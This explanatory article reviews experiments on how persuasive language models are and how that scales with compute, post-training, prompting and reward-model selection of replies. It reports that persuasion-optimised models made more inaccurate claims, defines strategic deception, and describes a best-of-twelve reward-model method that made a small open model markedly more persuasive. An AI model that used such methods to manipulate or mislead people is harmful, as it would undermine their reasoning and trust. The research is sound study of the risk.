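# How persuasion, personalised manipulation and deception by language models change with capability

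## What do persuasion, manipulation and deception mean here, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns of language from an enormous body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People ask these systems for facts and advice, and the answers sometimes change what they believe or do. A company, political campaign or fraudster can also instruct a model to change people's minds. Over the past few years, researchers have run experiments on tens of thousands of people to measure how well models persuade and whether they become more persuasive as they improve. The results are easy to misread, partly because "persuasion" covers both a doctor explaining a test result and a con artist deceiving a victim, and partly because studies report their effects in different units that look alike.

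### Kinds of persuasion

Influence is the broadest term in the usual taxonomy. Coercion is influence through threats or other incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication that they can, at least in principle, resist. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and count deception as a special case of manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, classify the terms the same way. Some philosophers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, so the claim that a model persuades people can mean different things in different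 papers.

When a man tries to sell a used car, everything he says to convince the buyer is persuasion. If he hands over the service history and suggests that she bring a mechanic, he is using rational persuasion, which offers open reasons and evidence that she can inspect and reject. If he notices that she hates to look stingy in front of her friend and keeps drawing the friend into the conversation, he is manipulating her, even though he has told her nothing false, because the pressure exploits or bypasses her reasoning. If he says the car has never been in a crash when he knows it has, he is deceiving her by deliberately causing a false belief.

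El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client about his body. Jones and Bergen suspect that in many cases there is no clear dividing line, such as when someone picks only the true facts that suit their argument. Rational persuasion can also cause harm, for instance if it convinces a parent to serve a nutritious meal to a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

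A model told to change someone's mind will probably mix sound argument with manipulation, and most large experiments aren't designed to separate them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that most earlier work studied persuasion or deception rather than manipulation itself. So if ten minutes with a chatbot moved opinion by ten points in a study, the result is only indirect evidence about manipulation, because the change could have come from sound arguments or from flattery and made-up statistics.

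Words like "intentional" and "deliberately" are also hard to apply to a computer program, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. This matters less for persuasion, since in the typical experiment a researcher supplies the intention by instructing the model to argue for a given view. Deception is harder to define because models often state falsehoods by mistake (usually called hallucination). Jones and Bergen let "deception" cover those cases too, because an outside observer often cannot tell what caused the falsehood. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers when its instructions or rewards favour truth, but gives false ones when they favour falsehood. This is about as close as a definition can get to "deliberate" without assuming that the model has a mind. This sense also matters more for forecasts, since a better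 model could well make fewer mistakes and still mislead people more effectively on request.

### The standard experiment

Most of the large studies share one design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it on 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. It goes like this:

1. The persuadee reads statements of a political opinion and rates agreement with them from 0 to 100.
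2. A computer assigns the persuadee at random, either to a conversation with a model that has instructions to argue for that opinion, or to a control group that has no such conversation.
3. Everyone rates the same statements again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's mean final rating from the treated group's mean final rating. The difference is the persuasive effect.

The conversations in this study ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Because participants are randomly assigned to talk to the persuasive model or not, the two groups should be similar in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait. Any difference between them at the end that is too large to be chance can therefore be attributed to the conversation. Dropouts can bias this comparison. For example, if people irritated by the chatbot leave early, it will look more persuasive than it is.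 Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held when they re-ran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

In a hypothetical study, the treated group ends at a mean of 62 and the control group at 55, so the persuasive effect is 7 percentage points (pp). To compare that with a study that used a different scale, such as a seven-point questionnaire, researchers often divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around the mean. If the standard deviation is 25, the effect is 7 / 25 = 0.28 standard deviations. On an issue where opinions are closer together and the standard deviation is only 15, the same 7 pp becomes 0.47 standard deviations, even though the average shift in opinion is no larger.

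The estimate also has sampling error. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such experiments would give a range containing the true effect. With 500 people in each group, the interval in the invented example is 7 ± 1.96 × 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or 3.9 to 10.1 pp.

This is where the first rating earns its keep. The subtraction in step 4 does not need it, but much of the scatter in final opinions was there before anyone talked to a chatbot, and researchers can strip it out by fitting an equation of this form:

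final rating = a + b × first rating + τ × treated + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, and τ (tau) is the persuasive effect. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the residual standard deviation falls from 25 to 15, and the interval narrows to 5.1–8.9 pp with no extra participants.

Without a control group, a change in people's beliefs does not show how much of the change the treatment caused. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue with people about conspiracy theories, belief fell by 13.83 points, or 0.65 standard deviations, among people whose chatbot was told to be brief. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, for example because people had to stop and think about the theory. The study's comparison between randomised groups is more informative. A chatbot told to avoid evidence and reasoned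 counterargument reduced belief by about 7 points less than the ordinary version did.

### What the control group does

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. After reading an article written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 43.5% of people agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of people who had read nothing. The article therefore raised agreement by about 19 percentage points.

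If the control group does nothing, some of the measured effect may arise because any pleasant chat with a computer makes people a bit more agreeable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

Other researchers compare the conversation with static text that argues the same case, so the effect they measure is only what conversation adds beyond reading. The choice of comparison can change the measured effect about threefold. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 10.5 pp relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, but by 3.6 pp relative to people who had read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. The larger figure estimates a chatbot's effect on someone who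 would otherwise have heard nothing. A campaign deciding whether to replace its leaflets with a chatbot would need the smaller one. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided information, so their effects should be compared with the 3.6 pp figure rather than the 10.5 pp one.

Effects reported in percentage points can also measure different things. The propaganda figures measure the share of people who agree. The figures from the 2025 political experiments measure movement on an opinion scale, so an average of 7 pp could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. In a donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, one percentage point meant that people gave, on average, one extra penny to charity out of a £1 bonus. The average effect also depends on who takes part. In the 2025 experiments, it was 9.4 pp overall and 15.2 pp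 among people who disagreed at the start and so had more room to move.

Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems, without measuring whether it changes anyone's mind. Noels and colleagues classify these ratings as proxies, which can suggest persuasion but cannot show that anyone's opinion or behaviour changed.

### Four meanings of "capability"

Whether persuasion grows with capability depends on which variable represents capability, and there are at least four options. Pre-training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's main training run, and is the usual measure of its scale. Post-training is the training after that run that shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by turning a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. The other two are release date and the model's score on general benchmarks, which are standard tests of things like knowledge, reasoning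 and following instructions.

The four do not rise together, so it matters which one a researcher chooses. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, which had about the same pre-training compute by outside estimates. The later version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive. Plotted against release date, the two results show a steep rise in under eight months, but plotted against compute they show no trend, because both models sit at about the same point on that axis. The difference presumably comes from post-training, which is hard to plot because it has no natural unit and developers of commercial models mostly keep its details private. Researchers can get round this by giving identical post-training to open models of different sizes, whose internals anyone can download. This isolates the effect of compute, but the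 models studied differ from the ones most people use.

Release date is the most convenient measure of capability but the hardest to interpret, because a newer model may differ from an older one in both compute and post-training, and experimental methods also improve over time. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to argue with facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then used that strategy from the start in their 2026 experiments on opinion. If the later effects are larger, the prompt may explain part of the difference.

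A low benchmark score can reflect a model's refusal to persuade rather than an inability to do so. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran fifteen models through automated tests, most of which use another model as the persuadee. Models with higher general capability scores did better on most tests of rational persuasion but worse on one that required them to argue for a factual falsehood, largely because they refused more often.

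### Attempts and effects

A low score of that kind reflects refusals and is weak evidence of what the same model would achieve if it complied. This is why propensity, how often a model attempts manipulation under given instructions, is distinguished from efficacy, how far people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result.

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Researchers can estimate it by counting manipulative passages in transcripts, but interpreting the count requires knowing whether the model was told to use such tactics or was only given a hidden goal, with no instructions on how to reach it. Efficacy is how well the tactics work on people, and measuring it requires human participants and a control group. Either can be high while the other is low. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently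 predict their success.

The difference between propensity and efficacy also matters for trends. Safety training could lower propensity from one model to the next while efficacy rises. A count of attempts would then look reassuring until someone found instructions to manipulate that the model followed. Efficacy figures don't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a person who changes her mind after a conversation may have responded to its manipulative parts, its honest parts, or both. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative".

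## How much does persuasiveness grow with model size, and how much with training and prompting?

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models are more persuasive than smaller ones. Each of 24 models wrote three messages of roughly 200 words on each of ten policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part in the study. Most read one of these messages and then rated their agreement with the policy, while a control group rated the policy without reading a message.

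The researchers measured size by the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. Twenty-two of the models were open, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. These all received identical post-training on 10,000 general examples of instructions and good answers, with no special training in persuasion. The other two were leading commercial models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their developers keep the sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

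Larger models were more persuasive. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), or about 0.9 points per doubling. Returns to size therefore diminish, since going from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters adds the same 0.9 points as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. Near the top of the range, the gains were hard to detect. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

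The small models seem to have been less persuasive mainly because they lacked basic competence at the task. The researchers scored every message out of three on whether it used readable English, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Models that averaged two or less had no persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, reading level, emotional language and moral language didn't predict it either. Both commercial models already had full marks, so extra size could not raise their score.

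The preprint claimed that size helps only to the extent that it makes models better at completing the task. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), calls task completion a "potential mediator". The weaker wording is right, because nobody can randomly assign coherence to a model, and a model that stays on topic is probably better at other things that the researchers did not score. The journal version also compares several curves and finds that one that levels off fits somewhat better than the logarithmic one, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

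A 200-word message gives a capable model little room to use its abilities, and nobody had trained these models to persuade. The next experiments gave models more room and trained them for persuasion.

### Conversations instead of messages

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies of conversational persuasion in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. The studies counted 76,977 participants in total, but these were 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one study. The 19 models tested included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced available in May 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken them.

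GPT-4o's conversations, like GPT-4.5's, were more persuasive than its written messages, at least at first. The difference for GPT-4o was 2.9 percentage points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but that study was smaller, and a difference of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

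Conversation's advantage over the written message may not last, though. At a follow-up a month later, GPT-4o's conversations retained 36% of their original effect in one part of the first study and 42% in another, which Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably call durable. But in the part that also included the written message, the message retained about half of its effect, leaving the two almost level at 3.2 pp for the conversation and 3.0 pp for the message. The estimate for the message is rough (1.5 to 4.5 pp), so conversation could still have a modest lasting advantage.

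### The fitted line

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers compared the persuasive effects of 17 models without any persuasion training with the models' pre-training compute. For open models, they calculated compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For commercial models, they relied on outside estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI.

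They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the logarithm by one, so it raises the predicted effect by b percentage points (pp). In the first study, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations, a was 1.39 and b was 1.59 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, has a compute of about 750 units. The logarithm of 750 is 2.88, so the predicted effect is 1.39 + 1.59 × 2.88 = 6.0 pp. The measured effect was 5.2 pp in the first study and 5.9 pp in the second.

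The line covers models with very different post-training. Ten of the 17 were open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, all on the same 100,000 general dialogues. Among these ten, b was 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25), which is the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale because their post-training was the same.

Even so, most of the gain came at the bottom of the range. Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model, moved opinion by 1.2 pp, and Qwen1.5-32B, with about 100 times the compute, moved it by 7.4 pp. Llama 3.1 405B used almost 50 times as much compute as Qwen1.5-32B but moved opinion by only 8.7 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues kept a straight-line fit because a curve did not predict significantly better, but a test on ten models has little power to detect a bend. About 11% of the people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B left before giving a final opinion, compared with 3% for GPT-4o.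 As with the written messages, part of the slope probably reflects whether a model can hold a conversation at all.

Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters for the 2024 single messages, and by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute for conversations. These slopes don't obviously support Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that scale could matter more in conversation than in single messages. The comparison is rough and could err in either direction, because the two measures of scale differ and the message experiment included even smaller models.

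For the seven models post-trained by their developers, b was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. In the second study, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both had an effect of 8.45 pp, although GPT-4o had perhaps 15 times the compute. Grok-3 had the highest estimated compute, but its effect was 9.05 pp, smaller than GPT-4.5's.

Scale may still matter at the frontier. The interval includes zero, but it also just includes the 1.83 found under controlled conditions. With only seven models, each with its own undisclosed post-training, nobody can tell whether Grok-3 underperformed because scale has stopped helping or because xAI's post-training didn't make it persuasive. The compute figures are also uncertain, since a table in the study's supplement lists GPT-4o at four times the value the researchers used in the main analysis.

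### Same compute, different post-training

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o gives a sense of how much post-training can matter relative to scale. As OpenAI supplied them, the August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 percentage points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, a difference of 3.2 points. The fitted line implies a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so matching that difference through scale would take about a hundredfold increase.

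Hackenburg and colleagues say that the gap between the two OpenAI versions exceeds the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. They use a gap of 3.50 pp, averaged over all the conversations in the third study, including those where the researchers had added their own persuasion training. For the versions as OpenAI supplied them, the gap is 3.15 pp, which is about equal to the expected gain, not larger. Seven months of undisclosed changes at OpenAI therefore increased persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to, assuming both versions came from equally large training runs, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

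One comparison in the same data doesn't need this assumption. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-72B both as a raw text predictor and as a finished chatbot. After the researchers gave the raw version their own general conversation training, its persuasive effect was 6.3 pp, while the effect of Alibaba's chatbot was 8.7 pp. Both had the same pre-training compute, so the 2.4 pp difference presumably comes from post-training, though Alibaba was probably not trying to make the model more persuasive.

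Different post-training doesn't always produce a gap like this. In a pilot for the 2024 message experiment, 2,325 people read messages from four versions of Llama-2-7B, one with Meta's own post-training and three that the researchers had trained on different public datasets. The versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. Post-training may matter more in a conversation, where a model has to respond to what people say, or the four versions may have been too alike.

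### Training a model to persuade

General post-training can make a model more persuasive by accident. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of making the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers trained Llama on the replies in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study, excluding all conversations with weak models.

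The other method used a reward model, here a model trained to predict how far a reply would move the listener. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 earlier conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, along with how much that person's opinion had changed.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far. This copy was the reward model.
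3. In each new conversation, Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored all the candidates, and the persuadee saw only the one with the highest score.

This second procedure leaves Llama itself unchanged. All the improvement comes from throwing away at least eleven of every twelve drafts.

The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
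|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.3 percentage points (1.9 to 2.8). Fine-tuning added 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Imitating successful conversations may fail because a conversation can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model said, such as the other person being unusually open-minded.

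With training, the small model's persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points, an increase of 51%. It then exceeded the 405B model without this training, which had 50 times as much compute, and matched the August 2024 GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of this size on a laptop, so Hackenburg and colleagues warn that actors with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

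This warning is fair, but copying the result would take more than a laptop. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone who wanted to copy the result would need a capable open model to replace GPT-4o and a similar amount of data on whose mind changed and by how much. A well-funded campaign or government could manage that more easily than a malicious individual acting alone.

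The same method had a much smaller effect on commercial models. It had no detectable effect in the second study (−0.1 pp) and added 0.8 pp in the third, where the reward model chose from 20 candidates. The weighted average was 0.6 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, so choosing among them gains little.

These figures probably understate what persuasion training can do. Every candidate reply used the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not switch from a story to a statistic when the story wasn't working. The researchers also used the scores only to pick replies, whereas developers commonly use reward models to retrain the model that writes the replies through trial and error.

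### Eight ways to instruct a model

Prompting takes far fewer resources than training. In each persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight strategies and put it in the model's instructions. One was a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how the other seven compared with it, averaged across the studies, and how many fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third study.

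| Strategy | Effect compared with basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice: use any of the strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling: use personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 | 6.9 |
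| Moral reframing: appeal to the persuadee's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the persuadee's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models given the information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points with the basic prompt. This may be surprising, because some theories of political reasoning hold that people dismiss evidence that threatens their group identity. Several of the less persuasive strategies come from research on getting round that problem. One of them, deep canvassing, began with volunteers talking to people on their doorsteps. It may well depend on the feeling that another human being is listening, so its poor result here is weak evidence of how well it works when people use it.

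### Do the claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt was the most persuasive because it led models to make more claims. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and on a sample its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, claim density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, and each additional claim went with an extra 0.30 pp of persuasive effect. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

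The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the information prompt did cause more persuasion than the basic one. The number of claims may not be the reason, because telling a model to use evidence also changes the tone and structure of its writing, and probably how authoritative it sounds. Nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so the link between claims and persuasion is correlational. The correlation of 0.77 is also based on just eight prompts, so the interval around it is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

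Several of the study's own results fit the explanation poorly:

- In the third study, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 pp less persuasive.
- Under prompts other than the information one, Grok-3 made 13.0 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 9.0 pp. The newer GPT-4o made 9.4 claims and moved it by 11.8 pp.
- The reward model raised the Llama models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would explain about 0.35 pp of its 2.3 pp gain.

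The participants' ratings, however, support the broader idea that information persuades. After each conversation, people rated how far they agreed that they had learned a lot. Across the eight prompts, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90. It seems likely that people change their views when they feel they are learning something, and that the number of claims is a rough proxy for this. If so, Grok-3 may state more facts than people want to hear.

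### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes 20 or more claims in nine minutes may not get them all right. The researchers gave 466,769 claims to a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this standard 81% of all claims were accurate, but several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

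| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.15 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt instead of others, newer GPT-4o | +3.53 | −16.2 |
| Information prompt instead of others, GPT-4.5 (third study) | +5.02 | −9.9 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 | +4.9 |
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.83 | +5.0 |

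As the last row shows, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when post-training stayed the same. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy when someone used prompts or a reward model to make a model more persuasive, and when OpenAI changed GPT-4o in unknown ways between August and March.

The percentage of inaccurate claims understates the increase in how many a person hears, because the number of claims rises as accuracy falls. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, of which 38%, or roughly ten, were inaccurate. The older GPT-4o, under the other prompts, made about one inaccurate claim in every three conversations. Grok-3 did worst, making 35 claims per conversation with the information prompt, fewer than half of them accurate.

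The accuracy ratings have some weaknesses. They agreed well with those of human fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but that check covered only 198 messages, all by the older GPT-4o, so nobody knows how reliable the ratings are for Grok-3 or GPT-4.5. Scores also varied between studies, with 70% of GPT-4.5's claims rated accurate in the second and 81% in the third, so comparisons within a study are safer. Within the second study, GPT-4.5 was 13 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

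### Do inaccurate claims persuade better?

If falsehoods were more persuasive than facts, any training for persuasion would push models towards lying. The evidence suggests, though not firmly, that they are not. In the second study, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 pp smaller than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 pp. Either the model largely ignored the instruction or its ordinary arguments already contained many made-up claims.

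Comparing all the experimental conditions is a bit more informative. In the third study, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 pp more persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost none (0.01 pp). Inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion in any of the studies once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. This evidence is also correlational, because nobody assigned inaccurate claims at random.

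So inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it, though why a claim is wrong makes little difference to the person being persuaded. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that carried out the study with several universities, gives a possible reason. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. If that is right, a model with better knowledge or access to a search engine might be able to stay both persuasive and accurate.

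### Everything at once

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation could be. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, excluding each conversation from the data used to make its own prediction, and then measured the actual effect of the top 500. The effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition, and 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed. The top 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

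The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives almost the same numbers as the accepted version, with 26.5 pp instead of 26.1. The two differ mainly in emphasis, as the preprint's abstract presented the limited role of scale and personalisation as "contrary to popular concerns", while the accepted version only describes their effects as smaller.

Someone with access to a good commercial model could get close to the maximum effect of 15.9 pp by telling it to argue with facts and evidence. In the third study, GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 15.5 pp with this information prompt, and the newer GPT-4o by 15.4 pp. Those averages include some conversations that used the reward model, but it added only about a point for either model. Personalisation added less than half a point on average across the studies.

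## Are newer models more persuasive than older ones and than skilled people?

Comparing a new commercial model with its predecessor can show whether persuasiveness has risen, though not whether compute or post-training raised it. Anthropic published an early comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024). Five Claude models from three generations wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on topics where few people have settled views, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. For each claim, three participants also wrote arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again.

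Anthropic divided the models into small, cheap ones and large, capable ones. In both groups, each newer model persuaded readers more than the one before it. The human-written arguments still scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, was small enough to be due to chance. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the effects. Durmus and colleagues had people read control arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and almost nobody changed their minds. Careless clicking is therefore unlikely to explain the effects, but people's views on space ethics might drift on a second rating even without an argument. Such drift would raise or lower every model's score equally, leaving the ranking unchanged. The differences between generations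 may also be less certain than they look, because the error bars on the published chart cover only one standard error either way, about half the width of a 95% interval.

Models were most persuasive when the prompt allowed them to invent facts and sources, but in the 2025 political conversations, telling them to make things up gave no advantage.

Anthropic's human writers were amateurs, but tests against professionals in the same period gave similar results. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, messages by OpenAI's GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, though it was more persuasive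 in three of twelve comparisons. In spoken conversation, its effect was 65% of that of human speakers.

### Seven studies with an average difference near zero

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that directly compared models with people. The studies had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 estimates. The paper converted the estimates to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

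The average effect was g = 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a lead of half a point, with an interval from about one point behind to two points ahead.

The near-zero average reflects models winning some contests and losing others more than it reflects models and people being equally persuasive everywhere. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation among the 12 results was beyond what sampling error would produce. Some of that variation is unsurprising, because the studies covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and topics from vaccination to propaganda, and some measured only how effective readers thought a message was. One of the studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), used a quiz contest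 to compare models with people paid to persuade.

No single factor explained the variation. Format, topic and model together explained 82% of it, and conversations favoured the models much more than single messages did. But the equation behind these results ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The factors overlap almost completely. All five estimates for the GPT-3 family came from single messages, and all three for Claude from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were health stories. With 12 estimates, the equation can't show which of these differences matters, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise.

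When they also added the studies one at a time in date order, the running average began slightly in favour of humans and moved to about zero by 2025. Models improved over those years, but researchers also switched from single messages to conversations, so the change doesn't show that newer models persuade better.

### Chatbots against champions

The human side of most of these contests was weak, either crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, or ready-made text that couldn't respond to the reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set out to find the best human persuaders they could and pay them to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments in the UK, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AI persuaders were ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

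The first three experiments covered opinions on ten policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or allow more immigration. A computer matched each persuadee with a human or a model, and the persuadee wasn't told which. The pair exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes. The models were instructed to use facts and evidence in their arguments.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (pp) | AI's lead (pp, 95% interval) |
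|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 crowd workers after four rounds of persuasion. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had three weeks' notice, chose the ten policy positions by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in all three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

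Skill clearly helped, since the debaters' effect was almost twice that of random laypeople. The models still moved opinion by about 12.9 percentage points. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

These results are averages, so Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who matched the AI, and found none. The best individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI's. The search had limited power, because a typical persuader held only 8 to 25 conversations and the statistical method pulls such noisy scores towards the group average. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 scores were nominally significantly above the AI's, compared with the roughly 16 that chance alone would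 have produced if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

### Coaching and speed limits

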